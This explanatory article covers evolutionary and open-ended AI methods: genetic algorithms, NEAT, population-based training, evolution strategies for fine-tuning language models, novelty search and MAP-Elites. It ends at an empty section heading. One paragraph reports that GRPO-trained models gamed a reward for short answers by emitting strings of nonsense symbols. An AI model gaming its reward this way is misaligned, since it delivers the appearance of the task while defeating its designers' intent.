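# Evolutionary and Open-Ended Methods in AI: How They Work, Whether They Could Produce General Intelligence, and What Selection Does to AI Agents

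## What are evolutionary and open-ended methods in AI?

Evolutionary methods in artificial intelligence are search procedures modelled on natural selection. A program holds many candidate solutions to a problem (the population) and gives each a score (its fitness). It keeps some candidates as parents and drops the rest, a step called selection. It then makes altered copies of the parents to form the next population. After hundreds of rounds, the scores have usually risen a good deal. Any such procedure is an evolutionary algorithm, whether the candidates are strings of bits, neural networks or pieces of computer code.

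Open-ended methods, which are related to evolutionary ones, aim to keep producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. Most machine learning, by contrast, ends when the system has solved the problem its designers set or has stopped getting better at it. Like evolutionary methods, open-ended methods are modelled on life on Earth. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) likened natural evolution to a single run of an algorithm that has lasted several billion years, has produced photosynthesis, flight and human intelligence, and shows no sign of finishing. Human intelligence explains much of the interest in these methods. Evolution produced general intelligence once without anyone designing it, so some researchers suspect that the right kind of artificial process could do so again.

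### The conditions for evolution

Evolution by selection does not depend on anything peculiar to living things. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in reproduction).
3. Parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance).

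While all three hold, the population will change.

Lewontin deliberately kept the principles general. Traits can be inherited through culture as well as genes, and variants do not have to compete for scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, but one divides faster, natural selection still occurs because the faster strain makes up a growing share of the total. Lewontin concluded that any entities in nature with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve.

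His simplest example was a test-tube experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues, in which bare RNA molecules copied themselves with the help of an enzyme. When the mixture contained a substance that hinders copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without that substance, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. A variant's fitness therefore depends on its surroundings, and changing them can change which variants selection favours.

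The three conditions imply that a population will change, but not that the change will be useful to anyone. In an evolutionary algorithm, the programmer tries to make the change useful by choosing the score. Copying provides inheritance, and a mutation operator, which is any procedure that makes a changed copy of a candidate, provides variation.

### One generation of a genetic algorithm

The best-known evolutionary algorithm is the genetic algorithm. Melanie Mitchell's *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (1996) works through an example small enough to follow by hand. The candidates are strings of eight bits, and a string's fitness is the number of ones in it. A person can see at once that the best string is 11111111, but the program uses only the fitness scores to guide its search.

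It starts with four random strings, whose average fitness is 3:

| String | Bits | Fitness | Chance of being picked at each draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00000110 | 2 | 2/12 |
| B | 11101110 | 6 | 6/12 |
| C | 00100000 | 1 | 1/12 |
| D | 00110100 | 3 | 3/12 |

The program first selects four parents. In each draw, a string's chance of being chosen is proportional to its fitness, like the size of a slice on a roulette wheel. The expected number of copies of a string is therefore its fitness divided by the average fitness, which is two for B and one third for C. Suppose the draws pair B with D and B with C. A was not drawn, by chance, even though it was fitter than C.

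The next step is crossover, in which two parents exchange parts. In this example, each pair crosses over with probability 0.7. B and D swap everything after the first bit, producing 10110100 and 01101110. B and C happen not to cross over, so their offspring are copies of their parents.

The last step is mutation, which flips each bit with a small probability, here 0.001. Suppose it flips the sixth bit of the first offspring and the first bit of the copied B. The new population is 10110000, 01101110, 00100000 and 01101110, with fitnesses of 3, 5, 1 and 5. The average fitness has risen from 3 to 3.5, although the best string of the first generation has been lost.

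Selection accounts for the whole gain. The four starting strings held 12 ones between them, and the four parents (counting B twice) held 16. Crossover moved ones from string to string without adding any, and both mutations happened to turn a one into a zero, which brought the total down to 14. Crossover and mutation still matter, because selection can only copy what is already there. The best string, B, lacks a one in the fourth place and in the eighth. D has a one in the fourth place, so crossover could bring it in. None of the four strings has a one in the eighth place, so only mutation can put one there.

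Practical versions differ from the toy example mainly in their size and a few fixes. Mitchell gives typical values of 50 to 1,000 for population size and 50 to 500 or more for the number of generations. Because results depend so much on chance, researchers usually average them over many runs. To avoid losing the best candidate, many programs copy it unchanged into the next generation, which is called elitism. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) used elitism but no crossover, so its algorithm is even simpler than Mitchell's.

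### Selection and gradient descent

Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, and most of them learn by methods other than evolution. A neural network is a program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights largely determine what the network does, so training a network means finding good weights.

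The standard way to find a network's weights is gradient descent. The training program measures the error in the network's output, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that error, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this process, perhaps millions of times. A foundation model, such as a large language model, is a big network trained this way on broad data so that people can use it for many different tasks.

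Reinforcement learning deals with problems where nobody can supply the right answers in advance. An agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives rewards. The aim is to maximize total reward over time. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in a given situation, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. One common approach, the policy gradient, lets the agent try actions and then adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely.

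Selection needs much less information than gradient descent. For a network with four million weights, gradient descent uses four million slopes at every step, while a genetic algorithm uses one score per network. This is a serious handicap, because comparing scores shows which network did better but not which weights were responsible. However, selection can be applied to more kinds of candidates. Gradient descent requires a candidate whose behaviour changes smoothly as its weights change, whereas selection can work on a wiring diagram, a robot's body or the text of a computer program, as long as something can score the result.

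The division between evolutionary and gradient-based methods does not quite match their names. Such and colleagues point out that policy gradient methods need only the gradient of the network playing a game, not the gradient of the game. They also describe the modern form of evolution strategies as a gradient method, because it scores many slightly altered copies of a network and uses the scores to estimate which direction of change would improve it.

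Selection works only if candidates' scores differ. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed this with a model that Mitchell and Forrest (1993) describe in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*. Each network in the model had 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2^20 (about a million) patterns of present and absent connections solved the task. All the other patterns scored the same, so selection alone never found the right one. Hinton and Nowlan then let the genome leave some connections open and gave each network 1,000 random guesses at filling them in, with higher fitness for networks that found the answer sooner. The population then found the complete pattern, because even this crude form of learning gave partial credit to genomes that were partly right.

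### Three ideas that are easy to confuse

Discussions of "evolving" AI tend to conflate selection over a population, training against other agents, and search without a fixed end. These methods are often used together, but each can be used without the others.

The bit strings went through selection over a population. The goal was fixed, and no string made the task harder for another.

When an agent trains against other agents that are also learning, the task changes as they improve, so a move that beat last week's opponent may lose to this week's. In self-play, the most common form, an agent's opponents or partners are copies or past versions of itself. Self-play doesn't require selection, because a single network can play against itself and improve by gradient descent alone. A champion game-playing agent trained this way is good evidence that training against opponents is useful, but it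 isn't evidence for evolution.

Open-ended search has no fixed goal. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm discards candidates that don't raise the score, and Stanley and colleagues object that this throws away stepping stones, candidates of little value in themselves that might have led to something valuable. Their example is a search that rewards only fast walking, which would discard a precursor to wings. Lehman and Stanley's novelty search algorithm instead keeps candidates that behave differently from earlier ones, whether or not they perform better. It still selects from a population, but it doesn't need opponents. Stanley and colleagues doubt that open-endedness requires evolution, since the human brain also seems to be creative in an open-ended way.

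An artificial world by David Ackley and Michael Littman, which Mitchell and Forrest also describe, comes close to combining all three. Simulated agents moved around a grid with food, predators and hiding places. They could reproduce if they gathered enough energy, and died if they starved or met a predator. Ackley and Littman wrote no fitness function, so an agent's fitness was how well it survived and reproduced among the others. Each agent inherited two neural networks. One stayed fixed for life and rated situations as good or bad, which gave the agent inborn goals. The other chose actions and learned from those ratings.

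Ackley and Littman found that populations with both evolution and learning survived longest, those with learning alone survived nearly as long, and those with evolution alone died out much sooner. Early in a run, the genes for one inherited goal, rating nearness to food as good, stayed much the same across the population because agents needed that rating to learn to approach food. Later, agents were born already approaching food, so selection no longer preserved the rating and its genes began to vary. Mitchell and Forrest add that nobody had fully analysed this effect or measured its strength, so it is better treated as a suggestive case than as a law.

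### A short history

In the 1950s and 1960s, several computer scientists independently began using evolution as an engineering tool. In Germany, Ingo Rechenberg introduced evolution strategies to optimise devices such as airfoils, at first with a "population" of one parent and one mutated offspring. Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh evolved simple abstract machines by random mutation. John Holland, at the University of Michigan, invented genetic algorithms and set out their theory in a 1975 book. According to Mitchell, Holland wanted to study adaptation as it occurs in nature and bring its mechanisms into computers, rather than solve a particular problem. His main innovations were large populations and the use of crossover.

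The artificial life worlds of the 1990s, including Tierra, Avida and Polyworld, pursued the scientific side of that programme. Their builders filled them with evolving programs or creatures and hoped that complexity and variety would grow rapidly. In 2017, Stanley and colleagues judged that none of these worlds had come anywhere near the complexity and variety of nature.

Other researchers used evolution to develop neural networks, an approach called neuroevolution. Most early systems fixed the network's structure in advance and evolved only the weights. Researchers disagreed about whether evolving the structure as well was worthwhile. Frédéric Gruau and colleagues evolved both and solved the hardest version then available of a standard test, balancing poles on a moving cart, but a method with a fixed structure later solved the same problem five times faster.

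In *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002), Stanley and Miikkulainen argued that evolving a neural network's structure is worthwhile if done properly. Their method, NEAT, addresses three difficulties in doing so.

Crossover tends to damage neural networks. Suppose two networks contain the same three working units, in the order A, B, C in one and C, B, A in the other. They behave identically, yet crossing them can produce C, B, C, which has lost A. With n such units there are n! equivalent orderings, so the problem grows quickly with n. To reduce this problem, NEAT records when each piece of structure first arose and, when two networks cross, lines up the pieces that share an origin.

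A newly added unit or connection also tends to make a network worse at first, because its weights have not had time to adjust, and selection would normally remove it at once. NEAT therefore groups similar networks into species whose members share their fitness. New designs compete mainly within their own species while their weights adjust, and no single species can take over the population.

Finally, NEAT starts with small networks, because a search that starts from large random ones wastes effort on parts that have never been shown to help. The first networks have no hidden units (units between input and output), as the follow-up paper *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* explains, and mutation adds structure over the generations.

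On pole balancing, NEAT was 25 times faster than Gruau's method and five times faster than the fixed-structure method. Stanley and Miikkulainen, who invented NEAT, also disabled each of its components in turn and found that all were necessary. They ran these comparisons themselves, on one family of small control problems, but the tests with disabled components make it hard to attribute the result to luck.

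For another fifteen years, it remained doubtful whether these methods could work for the much larger networks of deep learning. In 2017, Such and colleagues used a plain genetic algorithm to evolve a network with over four million weights to play Atari games. It performed about as well as the well-known reinforcement learning methods they compared it with, though they called the comparison preliminary. Many researchers had assumed that such a simple algorithm would fail at that scale.

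Random changes to a program's text nearly always break it, which long limited what evolution could do with code. In the most recent shift, which began in about 2022, researchers have used language models as the mutation operator, so that the model writes the changes. A model trained on a lot of human code can propose edits that often run and sometimes improve the program. The same idea has since led to coding agents that modify their own code.

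## How does selection over a population train a neural network?

Population-based training uses gradient descent to find a network's weights and selection to tune the settings of the training process. Evolution strategies instead use the scores of candidate networks to update the weights directly.

### Population-based training

Someone has to choose the settings of every training run. The most important is usually the learning rate, which fixes how far gradient descent moves the weights at each step. Too low a rate wastes time, and too high a rate keeps the weights from settling. Researchers can try one setting after another, which is slow, or start many runs at once with random settings and keep the best, which spends most of the computing on bad settings. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed a compromise in which weak runs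 copy strong ones partway through:

1. Many learners train in parallel by gradient descent, each with its own weights and settings.
2. After a stretch of training (one to ten million steps in the game experiments), a learner compares its score with the others'.
3. A learner in the bottom fifth drops its weights and settings and copies those of a random learner in the top fifth.
4. It multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8 at random and goes on training.

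Here is one round with four learners and invented numbers. With so few, only the worst copies the best.

| Learner | Learning rate | Score | What it does next | New learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001 | 42 | continues | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.0003 | 55 | continues | 0.0003 |
| C | 0.001 | 61 | continues | 0.001 |
| D | 0.01 | 18 | copies C, draws 0.8 | 0.0008 |

Suppose D overtakes C in the next round, and A, now the worst, copies D and also draws 0.8. A's learning rate becomes 0.00064. If A ends up with the best network, its weights will have trained on a schedule that nobody planned, at 0.001, then 0.0008, then 0.00064. A single fixed rate would have to be a compromise between the rates that suit early and late training.

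Jaderberg and colleagues tested whether the schedule matters by training agents throughout with the settings that a population had reached by the end. These agents did worse than agents trained with the full method. On an English-to-German translation task, the population found a learning-rate schedule much like the one experts had tuned by hand, and scored slightly higher (22.65 against 22.30 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality). Selection can work directly on BLEU, even though BLEU has no usable gradient.

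Compared with random search using the same number of learners, the method raised average scores from 93% to 106% of human performance on 15 levels of a 3D environment, from 147% to 181% on four Atari games, and from 36% to 39% on small StarCraft II tasks. DeepMind, which developed the method, later used it for game-playing agents and the agents in its XLand project.

The method's main weakness is that it is greedy. Suppose a lower learning rate raises the score immediately because the weights settle, while a higher rate would have produced a better network fifty rounds later. The other learners copy the low-rate learner long before the high-rate one can overtake it. Copying also reduces diversity. In the four-learner example, three learners descend from C after only two rounds, so if C's weights are heading toward a poor solution, most of the population is too. Jaderberg and colleagues found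 that populations of ten or fewer gave more variable and sometimes poorer results, and that 20 to 40 learners were enough for steady gains.

### Deriving evolution strategies

Population-based training selects among a few settings, while gradient descent trains the network's millions of weights. Evolution strategies use scores to update the weights too. The program makes many copies of the current network, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores them. It then moves the original network's weights towards the noise that produced high scores.

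The rule has an exact justification, which Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) set out in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*. Let θ be the network's weights, F the score, σ the noise scale, and ε the noise, with an independent draw from a standard bell curve for each weight. The aim is to raise the expected score of the noisy copies:

J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]

Write x for the weights of one copy. The probability density of x is proportional to exp(−|x − θ|²/2σ²). Moving θ shifts this bell curve but doesn't change the score of any particular x, so only the density has to be differentiated. Its derivative with respect to θ is the density times (x − θ)/σ². Since x − θ = σε, that factor is ε/σ, which gives

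∇J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε) × ε] / σ

So the gradient of the expected score is the average of score times noise, divided by the noise scale. This formula doesn't use the slope of the score function F, so F can have jumps or be the output of a program that nobody can differentiate.

To check the formula, take F(x) = −x² at x = 1, with noise of +0.1 or −0.1, so that σ is 0.1 and ε is +1 or −1. The copies at 1.1 and 0.9 score −1.21 and −0.81. Multiplying by ε gives −1.21 and +0.81, which average −0.20, and dividing by 0.1 gives −2. The true slope, −2x, is also −2. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) shows that pairs of opposite noise measure the slope of any quadratic function exactly. On other curves there is a small error. For F(x) = x³ at x = 1, the same calculation gives 3.01 instead of 3.

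### Why large networks seemed out of reach

With one weight, a single pair of copies reveals the whole slope. With a billion weights, a pair reveals only the slope along one random direction, which is almost at right angles to the direction of steepest improvement. Kaya and Hashemi give the size of the resulting error. If the score is roughly linear nearby, and the program tries N random directions both ways in a network with d weights, then

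expected squared error = (d + 1)/N × (length of the true gradient)²

For a billion weights and 30 directions, the error is typically almost 6,000 times as long as the gradient. Reducing the error to the length of the gradient would take about a billion directions. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, computes all billion slopes in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

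Early successes stayed well below that scale. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans, Ho and colleagues matched reinforcement learning on control tasks and games, though their method needed more trials. The method was attractive because it ran easily on many machines at once. Each machine could regenerate the others' noise from a shared random seed, so they only had to exchange scores. In the same year, the genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues, which also made a simulated humanoid walk, trained networks with up to four million weights. Language models then grew to billions of weights, and most researchers assumed that searching that many weights with random noise was hopeless.

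### Thirty copies of a language model

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, reported that it wasn't. They fine-tuned language models, taking models already trained on large amounts of text and training them further on one task. In each round, their program made 30 noisy copies of the model and scored each copy's answers to the training questions. It converted the scores into z-scores (how many standard deviations each lay above or below the round's average), multiplied each copy's noise by its z-score, and moved all the model's weights by the average of the results.

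Their main test was Countdown, in which the model must use arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950. They compared the method with PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning methods for language models. GRPO generates a group of answers to each question and uses gradients to make the above-average ones more likely. All methods had the same number of training evaluations. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

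| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO (groups of 30) | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
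| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

A second test rewarded a model for short answers. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, GRPO sometimes produced strings of nonsense symbols, which scored well because they were short. Evolution strategies had no such penalty either, but didn't do this in any of the reported runs. Qiu and colleagues suggest that such tricks tend to be fragile. Evolution strategies reward a group of similar networks together, and most networks similar to one that uses such a trick would score badly. The idea is plausible, but one small task is weak evidence for it.

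A later study did not reproduce evolution strategies' large lead on Countdown. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared Qiu and colleagues' implementation of evolution strategies with a different implementation of GRPO, on two models and four tasks. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by three or four points. Qiu and colleagues had tested the same two models on Countdown. With the one-billion-weight Llama, evolution strategies scored 16.8% in the earlier study and 15.2% in the later one, while GRPO rose from 13.0% to 37.6%. With the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen, evolution strategies rose from 37.3% to 53.0%, and GRPO from 14.8% to 56.4%. Much of the original lead on these two models therefore seems to come from a weak GRPO baseline, even though Qiu and colleagues searched for good GRPO settings for each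 model.

A third comparison slightly favored evolution strategies instead. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) trained a four-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. After 300 rounds, evolution strategies beat GRPO on all four, by between 1.5 and 5.2 points. The three studies suggest that the two methods are about equally accurate on small models and narrow tasks, which is remarkable because evolution strategies were not expected to work on models with this many weights.

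### Populations of a million

Sarkar and colleagues instead made the population very large. This is usually impractical because graphics processors are slow at moving the data it requires. A network's weights are stored in large matrices, and each noisy copy needs its own noise matrices of the same size.

Their method, EGGROLL, builds each noise matrix by multiplying one column of random numbers by one row. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns then needs 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. All copies share the large calculation with the original weights, and each adds a correction that takes little computation. With large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster for models with a billion weights, and training ran at up to 91% of the speed of using the model without training it. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that, at this matrix size, using such simple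 noise adds only about 0.1% to the sampling error.

Sarkar and colleagues mostly tested RWKV-7, a recurrent language model that needs little memory for each text it generates. On Countdown, using one processor for the same amount of time, the 1.5-billion-weight version reached 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. EGGROLL also beat GRPO with a seven-billion-weight version on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. EGGROLL improved a 14-billion-weight version from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 AIME. GRPO needed too much memory to provide a comparison at that size. The choice of model favoured EGGROLL, which could run 1,024 generations at once on a processor where GRPO could run 64. On Qwen models, which have the more common transformer design, the two methods performed about equally.

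Kaya and Hashemi have since reduced the computation EGGROLL needs for each update. EGGROLL scores every noise direction twice, once with the noise added and once with it subtracted. Their version scores each direction once and compares the result with the average score of the other copies. In about 29 hours of training a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, it made 523 updates instead of 200, and accuracy on a set of harder mathematics problems rose from 44.7% to 52.8%. They compared it only with EGGROLL, so we can't tell how it would perform against gradient-based training. They also found that quadrupling the noise scale cut the average reward by 70% to 100% in smaller models, so the method is more sensitive to its settings than Qiu and colleagues' results had suggested.

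### Why thirty copies can be enough

The error formula still holds for language models. Thirty copies give a terrible estimate of the gradient, and the method works anyway.

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) splits each update into a useful part, along the gradient, and a useless part, at right angles to it. In the paper's simplified model, the useful part has an average length of α, the step size, regardless of the number of copies. The useless part is much longer, at about α√(d/N), but it does harm only if the score drops in those directions. If the score hardly depends on most directions, the network can move a long way sideways while its score slowly rises.

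Hoy and colleagues' measurements closely match this account. If nearly all the movement is a random walk, the weights should travel about α√(dT/N) in T rounds. With their step size (α) of 0.00075, 30 copies (N) and about four billion weights (d), that comes to 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO reached similar accuracy after moving the weights by 1.0 and 1.8.

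A pretrained model may be especially suited to this kind of search. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning has a low "intrinsic dimension", meaning that changes in relatively few directions are enough to learn a new task. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that useful variants are rare around the weights of small models but common around those of large, well-trained ones. In its experiments, sampling random variants, keeping the best and combining their answers by vote was competitive with PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies.

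Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced these gains in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* but doubt the explanation. Adding a random bias to the model's output scores for possible next words, without changing the weights, worked as well or better on most reasoning tasks. The gains may therefore come from varied answers and voting rather than from experts near the original weights. This weakens one explanation of why random search works on large models, but it doesn't affect the measurements of how evolution strategies move the weights.

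Dailey and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles. After a certain point, all 30 copies were nearly always worse than their parent, yet the parent kept improving, which ordinary selection cannot explain. The function −x² illustrates how this can happen. At x = 0.01, close to the peak, the parent scores −0.0001. The copies at 0.11 and −0.09 score −0.0121 and −0.0081, so both are worse. The formula still gives −0.02, the true slope, because it uses the difference between the copies. In a very large network, all noisy copies lie at almost the same distance from the parent, which lowers their scores by a similar amount, so their ranking still shows which directions are better.

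Dailey and colleagues also tried moving the parent a small step towards only the best of the 30 copies. This improved the model, but clearly less than using the weighted average of all 30.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues from the same mathematics that direct search over all the weights is "ineffective and unstable" at this scale. It proposes searching a much smaller space built from directions that gradient descent has already found. Its premise that most of each update is useless agrees with Hoy and colleagues' measurements, but its conclusion about direct search is too strong, since direct search has raised accuracy in several independent studies.

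The number of copies needed also depends on the scoring. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that with right-or-wrong rewards, the copies in a small population may all get the same score, which leaves nothing to learn from. Z-scores can make matters worse. With two copies, any difference in score becomes +1 and −1, so a trivial difference moves the weights as far as a large one. Thirty copies worked for certain models, tasks and rewards, but there is no reason to expect that number to work everywhere.

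### When selection beats gradients

Selection has the clearest advantage when there is no usable gradient. Sarkar and colleagues used it to train a small language model from scratch with weights that were all 8-bit integers, which ordinary gradient descent cannot adjust smoothly. Selection also helps when memory is limited, because evolution strategies need little more memory than it takes to run the model. Backpropagation has to store the network's intermediate results, and the usual optimisers store extra values for every weight.

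When gradients are available and there is plenty to learn from each example, selection usually takes much more computation than gradient descent. In pretraining, every character of text provides a correct answer to learn from. Sarkar and colleagues' integer model predicted text better than a similar-sized transformer trained by basic gradient descent (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, where lower is better), but it needed a population of 1,048,576 and about 180 times as many processor-hours. A population of two did far worse, so the small populations that work for fine-tuning do not work for pretraining. Selection might still make sense if data were scarce and computing power plentiful.

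Evolution strategies can also damage what a model already knows, because the sideways drift can eventually become harmful. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 rounds, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10% below its best. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. Hoy and colleagues found a similar loss after training on four tasks in a row. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. However, the score on a test of following instructions rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 with GRPO. Stopping early limits the damage. With 100 rounds per task instead of 300, the model kept most of what it had learned on the earlier tasks, but reached somewhat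 lower accuracy on each task.

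## Why search without a fixed goal, and how long can such a search stay inventive?

Population-based training and evolution strategies both follow a score, so they work only if a rising score means that the search is getting closer to what its designers want. Sometimes a rising score instead means that the search is moving further away. Suppose robots have to find their way through a maze and are scored on how near the exit they stop. If a dead end runs close to the exit, separated from it only by a wall, robots that drive into it will score well. If the real route first leads away from the exit, robots that start along it will score worse than those in the dead end, and selection will remove them.

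Researchers call such a problem deceptive. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) compare it to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips two fingers more tightly the harder they pull apart. To get free, you have to push your fingers together first, which looks like a step in the wrong direction. They add that deception probably gets worse as goals become more ambitious, because it is harder to write a score that rewards the early steps. A designer can set easier intermediate goals only if they already know which steps lead to the final one.

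### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's remedy is novelty search, which rewards new behaviour instead of progress. The programmer first decides what counts as behaviour. For the maze, they used the place where the robot stops. The program keeps an archive of behaviours that were highly novel when they first appeared. A new robot's novelty is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ, in the archive and the current population:

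ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

As robots pile up in one place, stopping there earns less and less.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The exit is at (9, 10), earlier robots stopped at (9, 8), (8, 9) and (2, 5), and k is 2.

| New robot | Stops at | Distance from exit | Distances to two nearest neighbours | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (9, 9), in a dead end | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
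| Q | (2, 9), in an unexplored corridor | 7.1 | 4 and 6 | 5 |

A search for closeness to the exit would breed from P, and novelty search would breed from Q. (Lehman and Stanley squared the distances, which gives the same ranking here.)

The novelty score contains no information about where the exit is. Robots reach it anyway because, once they have stopped in all the easy places, the only new places left are beyond the harder turns. The same can happen with a two-legged robot. At first it can do something new just by falling over differently, but it soon runs out of simple ways to fall and has to stay upright for a while to do anything new. In a simulated walking task, novelty search produced robots that walked significantly further than those produced by a search whose objective was walking.

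In the maze experiments, Lehman and Stanley evolved the robots' neural networks with NEAT, using the same settings but three ways of selecting parents. Each run tested up to 250,000 robots. The table shows how many runs out of 40 solved the maze.

| Maze | Closeness to exit | Novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 3 | 39 | 4 |

To solve the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average, while the search that rewarded closeness to the exit needed about 56,000. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness worked no better than choosing parents at random. Lehman and Stanley built both mazes to be deceptive, so we can learn from the results how badly a misleading score can hurt a search, but not how often real problems have one.

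The designer's knowledge also comes back in through the choice of how to describe behaviour. Describing a robot by where it stops works well because the task is to reach a place. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. That description does not distinguish a robot in a dead end from one in a promising corridor if both are equally far from the exit.

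### When novelty is too cheap

The main objection to novelty search is that most new things are worthless, so in a large enough space it could keep finding them forever. Lehman and Stanley found such a case themselves when they removed two outer walls of the hard maze, which let robots drive off into an empty plain. Every spot on the plain was new, and reaching it took no skill at steering around walls. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Search that rewarded closeness to the goal did no better, solving it in 2 of 100.

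Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, also say that novelty search works poorly in very large behaviour spaces. However, size alone doesn't seem to be the problem. In another experiment, Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times as it moved through the enclosed maze, describing its behaviour with 400 numbers instead of two. Novelty search still solved the maze consistently, with no significant loss of speed. Lehman and Stanley suggest that NEAT helped because it starts with small networks, so it tends to try simple, regular behaviours before chaotic ones.

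The difference seems to be whether the search can easily produce novelty unrelated to the task. The walls of the enclosed maze prevented this, and the laws of physics partly prevent it for a walking robot. A program that writes text or computer code has no such limits and can produce new gibberish forever, so the search needs some way to tell worthwhile differences from worthless ones.

### Keeping the best of each kind

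One solution is to ask for good performance as well as difference, but to compare candidates only with others of their own kind. This is quality diversity, the search for many different solutions, each the best of its kind. Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites is a particularly simple version:

1. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features of interest, and divides each feature into ranges. This makes a grid of cells.
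2. The program creates some random candidates, measures them, and puts each in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in one cell, it keeps the best.
3. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a mutated copy of the candidate there.
4. It measures the copy and finds the matching cell. If that cell is empty, or its occupant performs worse, the copy takes the place.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the time runs out.

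Suppose the candidates are robots, the features are height and weight, and performance is speed. After step 2, the grid might hold robots with these speeds:

| | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 2 |
| Medium | empty | 3 |
| Tall | empty | 1 |

The next three rounds might go like this:

| Round | Parent | Mutated copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | short and light, speed 4 | medium and light, speed 3 | fills an empty cell |
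| 2 | tall and heavy, speed 1 | medium and heavy, speed 2 | loses to the occupant, speed 3 |
| 3 | medium and light, speed 3 | tall and light, speed 6 | fills an empty cell |

The fastest robot is now tall and light. Its parent was slower than its grandparent, so a search that bred only from the fastest robot would have dropped the parent after round 1. The tall and heavy robot is slow, but it also survives because no other tall and heavy robot is faster.

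Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to decide whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contained an object. The grid sorted networks by the total cost of their connections and by their modularity (how far a network splits into separate parts). In 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, random sampling or a form of novelty search. It also found the best single network, even though the ordinary algorithm selected only for performance. Mouret and Clune published these results as a preliminary draft and warned that the data might change.

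Mouret and Clune also traced the ancestry of some of the winning networks. Most parents came from nearby cells, but over many generations the lineages often wandered through distant parts of the grid. The best evidence that this wandering helps comes from an experiment they cite by Nguyen and colleagues. Searching all the cells together produced better solutions in each cell than running separate searches, which had the same goals but couldn't use one another's discoveries.

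The method needs a great many evaluations, as Mouret (2018) points out in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. The user also has to choose the features in advance, so the program cannot keep a candidate for differing in a way nobody thought to measure. With a fixed grid, the search is over once every reachable cell holds its best possible candidate.

### Picbreeder and the stepping-stone argument

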